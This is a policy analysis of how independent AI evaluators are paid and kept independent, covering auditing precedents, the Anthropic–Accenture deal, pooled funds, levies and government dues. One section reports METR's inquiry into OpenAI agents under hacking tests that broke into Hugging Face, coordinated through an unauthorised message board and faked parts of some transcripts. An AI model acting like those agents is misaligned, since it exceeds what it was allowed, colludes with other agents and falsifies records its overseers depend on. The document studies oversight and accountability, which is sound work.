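Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms, audited the energy company Enron until Enron collapsed in December 2001 after years of overstated profits. In 2000, Enron paid Andersen about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work. The total was less than 1 per cent of Andersen's revenue of about $9 billion, but it mattered much more to the partners in Houston who ran the account. The case suggests that a firm's size offers limited protection when the people doing the work depend on one client, though it doesn't prove that the fees caused the bad audits, since auditors can also miss fraud through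 incompetence.

The United States responded with the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. As Duflo and colleagues recount, the act put auditors of public companies under outside oversight and restricted the other services they could sell to the companies they audited, but companies continued to hire and pay their auditors. A proposal to force companies to change auditors periodically failed, despite support from three former heads of the country's financial markets regulator. In 2013, Duflo and colleagues knew of no reform anywhere that had fundamentally changed the incentives of outside auditors.

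### Anthropic's deal with Accenture

In September 2026, Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as an embedded evaluator and agreed to pay it directly. Faculty, Accenture's specialist AI business, will test models and their safeguards and assess whether the models behave as intended, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years. An investment of $1 billion averages $200 million a year, five times the example body's $40 million annual budget. These investments aren't fees, so they don't show how much Accenture will earn from Anthropic.

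Anthropic and Accenture already did a lot of business together. In December 2025, Anthropic announced a joint business group with Accenture and plans to train about 30,000 Accenture staff on its Claude models (Anthropic, 2025). Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Accenture therefore has more at stake than its evaluation fee, because its consultants could have trouble selling projects that use Claude if its evaluators found that Claude was unsafe.

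Anthropic said it was paying Accenture directly because the work was urgent, but that in the long term "funding should come from pooled or government sources", according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*. The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation* reported that Anthropic had already proposed this in June, in its policy framework for advanced AI.

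There is a reasonable case for direct payment until a pooled fund exists. Embedded evaluators can watch models during training, follow decisions about them and question employees. If Anthropic had waited for a pooled fund, this work might not have been done for years. Accenture, with annual revenue of around $70 billion, could also survive losing Anthropic's business, although Andersen could easily have survived losing Enron's fees.

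The arrangement lacks the main protections the researchers added in Gujarat. Anthropic chose its evaluator, and no outside body is known to have a right to recheck Accenture's work. Anthropic also acknowledged there were no standards yet for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

### An inquiry that used OpenAI's credits

METR avoids the problem of fees by refusing payment from AI companies, but an inquiry it carried out in August 2026 shows how many other things a developer can control. That July, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking skills had broken into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI asked METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to investigate.

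Two METR employees and a Redwood researcher working for METR spent six days at OpenAI. They used about $400,000 of free OpenAI credits, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). That is more than the $40 million example body would spend to employ one person for a year.

METR needed so many credits because it had to analyse about 1,300 agent transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long. It delegated most of this work to GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that had also taken part in the attack. METR acknowledged that its AI analysts were often unreliable and had made errors that the investigators missed for some time. OpenAI also controlled how fast the analysis could run. At METR's request, it raised the usage limit from 40 million tokens a minute to 180 million and later 400 million. It also switched off filters that were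 interfering with METR's work.

METR had raised enough money in 2026 that it could probably have paid for the credits, but it could not simply have bought the unfiltered model or the private transcripts. The credits were therefore the easiest part of OpenAI's help to replace, and paying for them would have left METR still largely dependent on OpenAI.

OpenAI also had a large say in what the inquiry covered. It set the dates, and the two sides agreed on seven questions. The questions did not cover whether OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the security breach had spread or whether the behaviour was part of a wider pattern. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) explained that OpenAI's own report gave the full account, from before the attack to the days after it. METR did not see OpenAI's report before publication and was not asked to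 check its claims.

OpenAI could remove any non-public information from METR's report except the general scope and terms of the inquiry. It allowed only thirty direct excerpts from the agents' reasoning, though METR's private version had more than a hundred. METR said OpenAI had removed nothing else important to the report's conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

METR's own account is the clearest evidence of pressure. Its investigators had no fee at stake, but they worried that their report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders to examine serious incidents in future. METR said this worry affected how it drafted, edited and redacted the report, although it stood by its substantive claims.

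METR's report was unflattering despite that pressure. METR found that about 1,200 agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. It also found that agents had faked parts of roughly 7 per cent of the transcripts it examined. When METR pointed out gaps in its data, OpenAI invited the team back twice and supplied more. But OpenAI had already disclosed the message board at a security conference on 5 August, so publishing these findings was a weaker test of METR's independence than breaking the news would have been.

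A commenter on *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior reasoning*, a LessWrong forum post about the inquiry, blamed OpenAI for the restrictive terms. The commenter wanted investigators to have the same access and editorial independence as the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates American air crashes. If developers would not agree to this, the commenter thought lawmakers should consider requiring it for sufficiently severe incidents.

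A theft gives a rough idea of how much free computing METR normally gets. Attackers stole one of its access keys and used about $600,000 worth of credits in three weeks, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Attackers Steal METR API Key and Burn $600,000 in AI Credits*. METR had received the credits for free and found the theft hard to distinguish from its researchers' normal use. Use at that rate would cost more than $10 million a year, about the entire computing budget of the $40 million example body.

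### What the proposed safeguards would change

On the day Anthropic announced its deal with Accenture, more than 100 people signed an open letter on terms for embedded evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) says that developers should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them. Evaluators should control what they write and accept no payment that depends on their findings. The letter also calls for several evaluators at each developer, protection from retaliation, and access like that of senior employees doing similar work.

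Accenture would probably fail the letter's condition on other business, but the letter doesn't rule out payment by developers. A fixed fee would meet the condition on payment even if the developer could decline to renew the contract after a damaging report. A separate condition addresses that risk by calling for funding that evaluators can count on after unflattering findings, but the letter doesn't specify how to provide it.

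The letter would limit redactions to a fixed period and a short list of reasons, such as security, privacy and intellectual property. OpenAI's right to remove any non-public information from METR's August report was much broader. Stronger publication rights would make it harder for a developer to suppress a finding. They would not help with questions the developer had kept out of the inquiry, and outsiders would still need access to the model to check the findings.

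Using several evaluators could help if they judge independently. Suppose each of three evaluators has a 30 per cent chance of playing down a serious flaw. If their decisions are unrelated, the chance that all three do so is 2.7 per cent. But if all three fear losing access to the same developer, it could be close to 30 per cent.

Competition could make the problem worse by giving the developer more replacements for a strict evaluator. Gujarat's plants had dozens of auditing firms to choose from, which helped them find cheap and lenient ones. Anthropic's agreement with Accenture is not exclusive, and Anthropic expects developers to use several evaluators at once, according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. Using several evaluators will protect against bias only if Anthropic can't quietly drop the one it likes least.

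The letter's conditions are voluntary for now. It calls for stronger standards and enforcement, and cites as an example AEF-1, a set of terms some evaluations have already adopted. The signatories include leaders or staff of METR, Transluce and FAR.AI, who all signed in a personal capacity. They know the practical problems well, but their organisations could benefit from rules that keep consulting firms out of the market.

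### Donors, former employees and governments

Some critics aren't satisfied even when evaluators take no money from developers. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many nonprofit evaluators are tied to the AI industry through their donors and staff. In this account, billionaires invest in AI companies and also fund charities that support evaluators, and people move between the companies, charities and evaluators. Much of the money comes from effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where donations do the most good and has long been interested in AI risk.

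One of Bak-Coleman's examples is Page Hedley, who worked as an adviser at OpenAI and led AI grantmaking at a charity before co-founding Guidelight, a member of the AI Evaluator Forum. Bak-Coleman asks how people would react if the companies were BP and Shell, and a similar chain of charities funded the groups that assessed them. Bak-Coleman also applies METR's own test for conflicts of interest, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would trust the assessment materially less. Bak-Coleman expects evaluators to reply that donors have moved their shares into charities, or that former employees have sold theirs, but argues that the structure can undermine public trust whatever individuals intend.

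The essay documents ties but doesn't show that they changed any findings. A stronger test would compare evaluations of the same model by groups with and without these ties. It's also unclear in which direction the ties would bias evaluations. A donor with money in an AI company might want reassuring results, while one who fears a catastrophe might favour groups that look for catastrophic risks and neglect more ordinary harms. Either preference could affect what an evaluator studies, even if nobody asks it to change a result.

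The evaluators are not known to have replied directly, but they have answered similar criticism before. The Straits Times reported that after critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, questioned METR's ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, METR said it refuses money from AI companies and their executives. In an earlier fundraising post, METR conceded that it was "definitely not immune from conflicting incentives", such as its free access to developers' models. It defended hiring people who might otherwise work at AI companies, saying evaluators need to understand the latest safety research.

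These answers cover direct payments and why some staff ties are hard to avoid, but not donors who hold stakes in developers or the doubts that Bak-Coleman thinks the public would reasonably have. An evaluator could reduce those doubts by publishing its donors' relevant investments and keeping staff with recent ties to a developer off that developer's evaluations. However, strict rules on staff ties would shrink an already small pool of qualified people.

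Government money would reduce dependence on both developers and donors, but it brings political pressure. A minister may not want a public institute to criticise a company that the government hopes will create jobs or supply its military, and a new government can change the institute's mandate. Public authorities can also ignore the evidence they collect. Duflo and colleagues found that the regulator in Gujarat considered the old audits so unreliable that it mostly gave them only a cursory review. Industry then went to court to abolish the audits, arguing that the regulator did not follow up on them.

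## Can developers pay jointly without choosing their examiner?

Developers can pay jointly without choosing their examiner if someone else decides what each developer owes and which evaluator examines it. No known fund does this yet for frontier AI. The closest existing fund, which the developers' own industry association now manages, pays for research on evaluation methods. American levies in auditing and drug regulation have supported large examiners for decades, although drug companies have collectively won a say in how their regulator works.

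### How a pooled fund separates payment from findings

In a pooled fund, developers pay into a common account and an administrator spends the money on evaluators. A rule sets each developer's charge before testing starts, and the administrator or a tax authority collects it. The administrator assigns an evaluator to each developer, at random where several are qualified, and pays a fee that covers the work. The evaluator sends its report to the developer, the administrator and any regulator.

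| Step | When a developer hires its own evaluator | With a pooled fund | Power the developer loses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setting the price | The two sides negotiate | A rule sets the developer's charge, and the administrator sets the evaluator's fee | Paying more for a kinder report |
| Choosing the evaluator | The developer picks | The administrator assigns | Shopping for a lenient evaluator |
| Renewing the work | The developer decides | The administrator decides, judging quality | Dropping a strict evaluator |
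| Receiving the report | Sometimes only the developer sees it | The administrator and regulator see it too | Burying bad news |
| Granting access | The developer decides | The developer still decides, unless a law requires access | None |

The evaluator in the previous section's example stood to lose an average of $900,000 by publishing a damaging report. If the administrator ignores whether reports are favourable when it assigns new work, that loss falls to zero. But a developer can still punish a strict evaluator by giving it slow or limited access. The fund's standard contract would therefore have to set a minimum level of access and let the evaluator publish any refusal to provide it.

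The contract also has to specify who sees which version of the report. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends giving companies a chance to correct factual errors, publishing a summary or redacted version, and sending the full report to the company's board and in some cases to regulators. Corrections need a deadline, because otherwise a developer could delay an unfavorable report until it had replaced the model.

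Someone must also appoint the administrator. If the developers do, they are still choosing their examiner, only less directly.

### Voluntary, opt-in and compulsory payment

Payment into a fund could be voluntary, opt-in or compulsory. In an opt-in scheme, members owe a fee set by a formula, but no developer has to join.

Free riding is worst when payment is voluntary, because every developer benefits from public trust in AI whether or not it pays. Suppose six developers split the $40 million example budget equally, at about $6.7 million each. If two leave, the other four must pay $10 million each, which gives them a reason to leave too. The developers that expect the worst results also have the most to gain by staying out, so the fund could end up examining only the most careful ones.

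An opt-in scheme can limit this by offering members something outsiders can't get. Fathom, a nonprofit that sponsored a California law on AI auditors, suggests that developers would join to gain a trusted signal and more legal clarity. But a valuable reward also gives members a reason to lobby for easier tests. Fathom argues in *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream* that participation should be mandatory where the risks are catastrophic, but prefers a voluntary system for harms to individual people and property.

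A levy is the most stable of the three and gives each developer the least control, because none can withdraw from it. It stops individual developers from buying lenient reports, but they still share an interest in lenient testing and can lobby the legislature for it.

### The AI Safety Fund

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, launched the AI Safety Fund in October 2023. The Forum's founding members, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, supported it, along with the Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, Schmidt Sciences and the investor Jaan Tallinn. The Forum's *AI Safety Fund* gives the fund's size as more than $10 million.

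Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* named the Meridian Institute, a nonprofit, as the fund's first administrator, supported by an advisory committee that included independent experts. In June 2025, Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum began managing the fund itself. Nothing suggests that this changed who got grants, but it removed a layer of separation between the developers and the grant recipients. A founding agreement could have prevented this by naming a replacement administrator in advance.

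The fund has made two rounds of grants. In December 2025, Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* listed 11 grantees, chosen from more than 100 proposals, who shared over $5 million. They included Apollo Research, FAR.AI and Faculty. Most of the projects developed new methods, such as automated red-teaming for biological risks and ways to monitor AI agents for scheming. They did not examine the donors' models, so the fund never tested whether developers would keep paying for unwelcome findings about themselves.

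The Forum plans to spend the remaining money on narrow projects that address urgent bottlenecks, which suggests a one-time fund rather than a yearly budget. Ten million dollars would fund the example body for three months.

A government-run pool has raised more. Britain's Alignment Project had about £27 million by February 2026, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK’s international coalition to safeguard AI development*. Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund* reported that OpenAI supplied about a fifth and said its gift would not influence the choice of projects. A public institute oversees that choice, which separates donors from project selection better than the AI Safety Fund now does. But like that fund, the Alignment Project funds research, and its donors can decline to give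 again.

### Proposals for a fund that examines its payers

Koivula and Tlaie (2025), in *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI*, proposed an AI Assessment Fund that would choose and pay evaluators for the companies that contribute to it. Each leading company might give 0.05 per cent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which is spending on long-lasting assets such as data centres and chips. They estimate this at $10 million to $50 million per company, about what a large listed American company pays for its financial audit. An independent nonprofit would run the fund and set standards for evaluators, who would have to rotate between companies after a set period.

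Koivula and Tlaie want the Frontier Model Forum to bring the founding members together and supply the first money, perhaps by expanding the AI Safety Fund. That would be quick, but the fund would depend on companies' willingness to join. The proposal also calls for sanctions on companies that retaliate against evaluators, but a company could escape them by leaving the voluntary fund. In the long run, Koivula and Tlaie look to clearer liability laws and cheaper insurance to give companies a commercial reason to accept testing.

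The clearinghouse that the Federation of American Scientists proposed in September 2026 would put more of the process under government control. This federal intermediary would accredit auditors, assign them to developers and help finance new auditing firms. This would make it hard for a developer to shop for a lenient auditor. But the industry fee would be opt-in, so a developer unhappy with neutral assignment could refuse to join. Congress could fix this by making the fee compulsory for developers above a certain size.

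Anthropic (2026) was less specific in the policy framework it published in June. It recommended that governments either fund evaluators or arrange pooled funding, and listed a common industry fund among several possible safeguards. It suggested that an agency could prevent "evaluator shopping" by rating evaluators and randomly assigning the best ones, particularly in high-stakes cases. Anthropic also hoped that a government agency would eventually be able to do the evaluations itself. But the framework mainly requires each developer to engage at least one evaluator, and Anthropic proposed no rate, collector or budget for a pool. A government could therefore adopt most of the framework while developers continued to hire their own examiners.

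*Frontier AI Auditing* considered industry levies and pools run by regulators, as well as payment by insurers or by businesses that use AI in high-stakes work. It described insurers as particularly promising because they lose money if they misjudge a risk. It recommended more research rather than a single funding model, because there is little evidence on how well the alternatives work. That caution is reasonable when choosing among them, but the Gujarat experiment is still good reason to move away from letting developers choose and pay their examiners.

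### California left payment with the developer

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813, the California bill on AI evaluators, into law on 9 September 2026. GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026) reproduces the final text. The law requires a state agency to set criteria for designating independent verification organisations, but it creates no levy or pooled fund to pay them. An organisation may charge the developer it assesses "at reasonable market rates", as long as neither the payment nor its size depends on the results. An earlier version would have created a commission with its own fee structure to offset its costs, but the final law does not include one.

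A developer can still choose a lenient evaluator or replace a strict one, and market rates can be too low to pay for proper work, as they were in Gujarat. But the law requires each designated organisation to report yearly on funding changes that affect its independence. This should at least help outsiders notice when an organisation depends heavily on a single developer.

SB 813 doesn't require developers to hire an auditor. Their main incentive to do so is that a court hearing a claim about harm from an AI system can consider an audit, though the audit doesn't decide the case. Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026) suggests that courts may treat an audit as a mitigating factor. Some developers may therefore want the cheapest audit that would look respectable in court.

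A companion law, AB 1405, makes AI auditors register with the state and bars them from checking their own earlier work. A 2025 draft on LegiPlex would have let the state charge auditors enrolment fees, but capped them at the cost of running the register, so they would not have funded any audits.

Other American lawmakers have focused on who may audit. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes an Illinois bill that would require developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue to retain an outside auditor every year. It also describes a federal draft from June that would require them to retain a licensed auditor twice a year. These measures would create steady demand for evaluators, but the developers would still be the customers.

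### What a levy on capital spending would raise

Fortune reported in October 2026 that Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta planned about $740 billion of capital spending for the year, taking the top of the range where a company gave one. A levy's yield is its rate multiplied by its base, the amount it applies to. At Koivula and Tlaie's rate of 0.05 per cent, this base would yield:

$740 billion × 0.0005 = $370 million

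The rate needed to cover the $40 million example body is much lower:

$40 million ÷ $740 billion = 0.000054, or about 0.0054 per cent

| Company | Planned capital spending, 2026 | Charge at 0.05% | Charge at about 0.0054% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $220 billion | $110 million | $11.9 million |
| Alphabet | $205 billion | $102.5 million | $11.1 million |
| Microsoft | $170 billion | $85 million | $9.2 million |
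| Meta | $145 billion | $72.5 million | $7.8 million |
| **Total** | **$740 billion** | **$370 million** | **$40 million** |

At the lower rate, a company would pay $54 for every $1 million of capital spending, so cost is a weak objection to a levy on these four companies. The higher rate would raise more money than evaluators could usefully spend at first. It would fund nine bodies like the example, with about 550 staff in total, but the field employs only a few hundred specialists. The revenue would also be almost 25 times the $15 million budget of the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. In *Check Before Launch*, Sexton (2026) considers that budget too small for testing models systematically.

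Total capital spending is a poor base, though. Amazon's figure includes warehouses and delivery equipment, and all four companies spend on computing unrelated to frontier models. Koivula and Tlaie would count only spending on general-purpose AI, so their fund would collect less than $370 million from these companies. Someone would then have to decide how much of the spending on a data centre counts as AI when the centre also stores customers' files.

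The same base misses computing that developers rent. OpenAI and Anthropic get much of theirs from cloud companies and would owe nothing on it directly, although the cloud companies might pass the levy on through higher rents. Charging developers on their rent as well would count the same data centre twice, when the cloud company builds it and when the developer rents it. A levy could avoid this by charging only the company that uses the computing to develop a model, whether it owns the machines or rents them.

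A fixed rate also makes the evaluator's income rise and fall with developers' investment. If the four companies halved their spending, a levy at 0.0054 per cent would raise only $20 million, while the models already in use would still need testing. It is safer to set the evaluator's budget first and then divide it among the developers, so that the levy base affects only each developer's share.

### Dividing the bill on other bases

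Three invented developers show how much the base matters. The first builds its own data centres and makes 90 per cent of the group's capital spending. The second rents most of its computing, but has the most revenue from AI and does the most training. The third is new, with no capital spending, 4 per cent of the revenue and 10 per cent of the training. A $40 million budget would divide as follows:

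| Base | Data-centre owner | Developer that rents | New developer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capital spending (90%, 10%, 0%) | $36 million | $4 million | $0 |
| AI revenue (40%, 56%, 4%) | $16 million | $22.4 million | $1.6 million |
| Training compute (40%, 50%, 10%) | $16 million | $20 million | $4 million |
| Flat fee | $13.3 million | $13.3 million | $13.3 million |

Fees could be based on AI revenue, which is a good guide to what a developer can afford and also covers developers that rent their computing power. But AI revenue is hard to measure when a company adds AI to a search engine or an office program without charging separately for it. A developer could also build a dangerous model before selling anything, and would then owe nothing.

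Training compute, the amount of calculation used to train a model, is more closely related to the reason for testing. Anthropic's framework would cover developers whose models need more than 10^25 operations to train, if they also earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research and development. A levy could use the same regulatory thresholds. But compute has become a less reliable measure of capability. *Frontier AI Auditing* warns against relying on initial training alone, because later training and the computing used to run a model now matter more than they did. A charge on compute would also require developers to reveal figures that many treat as trade secrets.

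Flat fees are easy to collect and hard to manipulate, but they burden new developers most. In the example, the new developer would pay more than eight times as much under a flat fee as under a revenue charge.

The best compromise is probably to split most of the budget by AI revenue and add a modest minimum charge for any developer whose training or research spending passes a threshold. The minimum would make developers with powerful models but no sales contribute, and the revenue share would keep the largest companies paying most of the bill. An auditor would still need to check what each company counts as AI revenue.

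### The fee that pays for inspecting auditors

The Public Company Accounting Oversight Board is the audit regulator that Congress created after Enron collapsed. Each year it proposes a budget, which the Securities and Exchange Commission, the American financial markets regulator, approves. The board then divides most of the cost among listed companies in proportion to their average market value, and bills brokers separately. Small companies pay nothing. Under the board's rules, an auditor generally can't sign a clean opinion for a company with an overdue fee, so even a company that dislikes the board has a strong reason to pay.

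The board's budget was about $400 million in 2025, ten times that of the example AI body, and its fee has provided a large, steady income for more than twenty years. But the money pays only for inspecting auditors and setting their standards, not for the audits. An AI levy on this model would fund rechecks of evaluations without changing who hires the original evaluators. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends a similar "auditor of auditors" for AI.

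The evidence suggests that the board's inspections improve audits. In *Does PCAOB Inspection Access Improve Audit Quality?* (2016), Lamoreaux compared foreign auditors of companies listed in the United States, based on whether the auditors' countries admitted the board's inspectors. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might fail and to report weaknesses in its financial controls. However, countries that admit inspectors may differ from the others in other ways. The result also concerns the inspections, not the fee that reliably paid for them, and a government could fund inspections through taxes instead.

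Inspections have not made bad audits rare. The board found serious deficiencies in 46 per cent of the audits it inspected in 2023 and 39 per cent in 2024. It picks many audits because they are risky, so the rate for all audits is probably lower.

The fee also did not protect the board from the firms it inspects. A board employee and former board staff hired by KPMG, one of the four largest accounting firms, gave KPMG staff confidential lists of audits the board planned to inspect. KPMG agreed in 2019 to pay a $50 million penalty. An AI evaluation body would face the same danger if developers hired its staff and learned in advance which tests it would run on their models.

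Congress can also abolish the board it created. In 2025, the House passed a bill that would have closed the board and given its work to the Securities and Exchange Commission, but the provision failed in the Senate. Companies that disliked the board could not have withheld their fees in protest, but they could have supported the bill.

### What drug companies got for their fees

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) is a closer match in one respect, because drug companies pay fees to the agency that examines their products. Congress introduced these fees in 1992, when companies and patients were complaining of slow reviews. A company pays one fee when it applies for approval of a drug and an annual fee for approved products. The application fee for a drug that needed clinical data was about $4.7 million in fiscal year 2026. The company owes this fee even if the FDA rejects the drug, and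 it can't choose its reviewers.

The FDA can collect the fees only if Congress keeps its spending on the agency above a set level. This discourages Congress from using the companies' money to replace tax funding. Shared AI bodies could use a similar condition, since a finance ministry might otherwise cut its contribution as soon as a levy began.

Congress must renew the fee law every five years. Before each renewal, the FDA negotiates performance goals with the industry, including how quickly it should finish reviews. No single company can punish the agency for an unwelcome decision, but the companies can bargain together over how the agency spends its time. In the first decade, the fees sped up approvals, but the agency could not use them to monitor drugs already on the market.

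The fees helped the FDA approve drugs faster. The General Accounting Office, which audits the federal government for Congress, found in 2002 that the median approval time for ordinary new drugs had fallen from 27 months in 1993 to 14 months in 2001. The agency had used the money to hire many more reviewers. Deadlines, better applications and other reforms could account for some of the improvement.

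The fees' effect on safety is less clear. *Industry Funding of the FDA* (Berndt, Gottschalk and colleagues, 2005) found no significant difference in the share of drugs withdrawn for safety reasons before and after the fees began. Withdrawals are rare, so the comparison could easily have missed a modest change. *Drug-Review Deadlines and Safety Problems* (Carpenter, Zucker and Avorn, 2008) found that drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline were more likely to later have serious safety problems than drugs approved at other times. FDA staff disputed some of the data. If the pattern is real, it suggests that the deadlines caused the problems, rather than reviewers favouring the companies that paid.

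Deadlines could do more harm in AI. According to *Frontier AI Auditing*, outside evaluators rarely get more than a few weeks with a model and often get only days, while a drug review takes many months. Developers that paid jointly might ask for guaranteed completion dates, and an evaluator short of time would have to drop some tests. A levy law should therefore let the evaluator set its own timetable, or at least report that it ran out of time. A company also can't sell a new drug until the FDA approves it. AI evaluators have no such power over models, so developers would be paying for nearly nothing but faster reviews.

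### Antitrust and the advantage to large firms

Antitrust law limits what competitors may agree on, and a joint fund gives developers several ways to break it. If they set evaluators' fees together, they are buyers fixing a price. They might also learn one another's spending or release dates, or write accreditation rules that keep a smaller rival out.

Safety bodies do face the last danger. In 1980, Allied Tube, America's largest maker of steel pipes for electrical wiring, packed a meeting of a private fire-safety association with new members to vote down the use of plastic pipes. A plastic-pipe maker sued, and in 1988 the Supreme Court ruled that the association's role in writing safety codes did not make Allied Tube immune from the suit.

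Koivula and Tlaie propose that an independent nonprofit run the fund, with input from industry and civil society. This helps if the nonprofit sets the fees and keeps each company's figures confidential, but it doesn't guarantee that a court would approve. An independent administrator can also disappear, as happened with the AI Safety Fund. A compulsory levy is safer, because developers that pay what a law requires don't need an agreement with one another.

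The other common objection is that small companies, unlike large ones, can't absorb the cost of a levy and its paperwork. Thresholds solve most of this problem. At Anthropic's suggested cut-offs, a start-up with modest revenue and research spending would owe nothing. The audit board exempts small companies, and the FDA can waive the application fee for a small company's first drug. A threshold does give companies a small incentive to stay just below it, but a charge that starts near zero and rises gradually would reduce that incentive.

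Large companies could still gain influence by paying most of the bill. In the calculation above, Amazon alone would supply almost 30 per cent of the money. Tying votes to payments would give the biggest developers the most control over their own examiner, so the law should give payers no votes on assignments or findings. The audit board works this way. The Securities and Exchange Commission appoints its members, and companies that pay larger fees get no extra say.

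In return for paying, developers could reasonably ask for the right to challenge billing errors, see how the fund spent the money, and object to an evaluator with a conflict of interest. An independent panel would have to decide objections to evaluators, since developers with a veto could reject evaluators until they got a lenient one.

All four companies in the levy calculation are American, so a shared body could depend on the US government alone for its levy money. Other governments could charge developers on sales in their own markets without American consent, but a country with few AI customers would raise very little.

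## How can participating governments divide the cost?

Most international organisations charge members according to national income, and a shared AI evaluation body should probably start from the same rule. Nobody has a good measure of how much each government benefits from testing, so charging by benefit would be difficult, although it sounds fairer. Income-based dues can leave one or two rich members paying most of the bill. A ceiling on each member's share limits this but raises dues for everyone else.

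The formula is the same whether a government pays its dues from general taxes or from a levy on developers.

### The rules that existing organisations use

| Rule | What a member owes | Whom it favours |
|---|---|---|
| Equal shares | Budget ÷ number of members | The largest economies |
| Ability to pay (United Nations, CERN) | Budget × share of members' total income, sometimes with discounts | Smaller and poorer countries |
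| Benefit or use (International Maritime Organization, World Trade Organization) | Budget × share of shipping tonnage or trade | Large economies with few ships or little trade |
| Self-chosen class (International Telecommunication Union) | Units chosen × price of a unit | Rich countries that choose a low class |

Equal shares suit groups of similar countries. If eight governments split the example body's $40 million equally, each would pay $5 million, a small sum for a large finance ministry. But a government with 0.5 per cent of the group's income would pay only $200,000 if shares were proportional to income. It would probably not join if it had to pay 25 times that amount.

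The United Nations has the best-known scale based on ability to pay. It starts from each country's share of the world's gross national income (the total that a country's residents earn), averaged over several years. It then deducts an allowance for foreign debt and gives countries whose income per head is below the world average a discount equal to 80 per cent of the percentage gap. A country with 5 per cent of world income and income per head 40 per cent below average would get 32 per cent off, so its share would fall to 3.4 per cent, and countries above the average would cover the difference. No country pays more than 22 per cent or less than 0.001 per cent. CERN's simpler scale divides the cost in proportion to members' net national income (gross income minus wear and tear on buildings and equipment), averaged over recent years.

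Many organisations borrow the UN scale, which lets them avoid arguing over statistics. The World Health Organization's members approve an adjusted version every two years, according to the WHO's *Assessed contributions*. The parties to the Cartagena Protocol, a biosafety treaty, agreed in advance to switch to the UN's 2025–2027 scale when it came out, according to the Convention on Biological Diversity's *Core Programme Budget of the Cartagena Protocol* (2025). Even tiny bodies can use it. UNCITRAL, the UN commission on trade law, chose it in 2025 for a planned advisory centre with a notional budget of about $4.5 million. At the UN's minimum rate, a member's share of that budget would be $45 a year.

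A body that uses the UN scale but has fewer members must raise every share until the total reaches 100 per cent, which can push a member above the UN's ceiling on any one share. The nine countries in the International Network together pay about 44 per cent of the UN's regular budget, and half of that comes from the United States. If those nine shared a budget on the UN scale, the United States would owe about half of it. A contribution from the European Union, the Network's tenth member, would lower the US share, but the members would have to avoid charging France twice, once as a country and once through the EU.

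The International Maritime Organization, which sets safety rules for shipping, charges members mainly by the tonnage of their merchant fleets, and the World Trade Organization charges them by their share of international trade. Curl recommends charging by measures like these because mandatory dues are politically unpopular, and governments may accept them more readily if those that gain most also pay most. But ships count toward the fleet of the country where they are registered, which often isn't where their owners live. Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands are therefore among the maritime organization's largest contributors, though they can recover the cost from shipowners through registration fees. Under the trade formula, small countries with busy ports, such as Singapore, pay a lot relative to the size of their economies, while the United States pays relatively little because trade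 is a small part of its economy.

The International Telecommunication Union, the UN agency that coordinates radio frequencies, lets each government choose how many units to pay. For years the United States and Japan both chose 30, although the American economy is several times larger. The rule avoids disputes over what a country can afford, but it invites free riding. The union relies on custom and prestige to keep large members' contributions high, and limits how far a member can cut its contribution at one time. A new evaluation body would not have an established custom of this kind.

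### What would count as benefiting from evaluation?

AI use is the nearest equivalent to trade or tonnage. The more a country's people and firms rely on AI, the more they stand to lose from a dangerous flaw. But developers hold most of the figures and may keep them secret, and nobody centrally records the use of models that people download and run on their own machines. A count of users would also give a student doing homework the same weight as a bank running its payment system. If governments supplied the statistics themselves, each would pay less by undercounting.

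Population is much harder to fake, but it has little to do with AI or wealth. Kenya would pay more than Canada because it has more people, although Canada's economy is over fifteen times larger.

Charging governments for each test they request encourages them to request fewer, since they can read published results without requesting anything. Suppose members request 80 tests a year, so that the $40 million budget works out at $500,000 a test. If they request only 40, the body still has to pay for most of the same staff and facilities, and the price rises towards $1 million, which gives members another reason to request fewer. A fee per request makes more sense for extras, such as repeating a test in a national language, where the government would pay only the added cost.

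A charge on developers' home countries would have a different justification, since those countries tax the industry and have the most power to regulate it. But they could dispute which developers are theirs. Google DeepMind, for example, is based in London but belongs to Alphabet, an American company. Developers could also move their legal seat to a country outside the body, much as shipowners register ships abroad. And the United States would pay most of the bill, though the body would need its cooperation to get access to models.

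For a joint research organisation, Curl suggests charging each country by the number of its researchers on staff. At CERN, Italy would pay more than Germany, because Italians make up 16.1 per cent of personnel and Germans 9.3 per cent. Curl would add a cap on dues and merit-based hiring to prevent gaming. Charging by headcount suits an evaluation body poorly, because members gain mainly from the findings, and a government might discourage its scarce experts from working there if each hire raised its dues.

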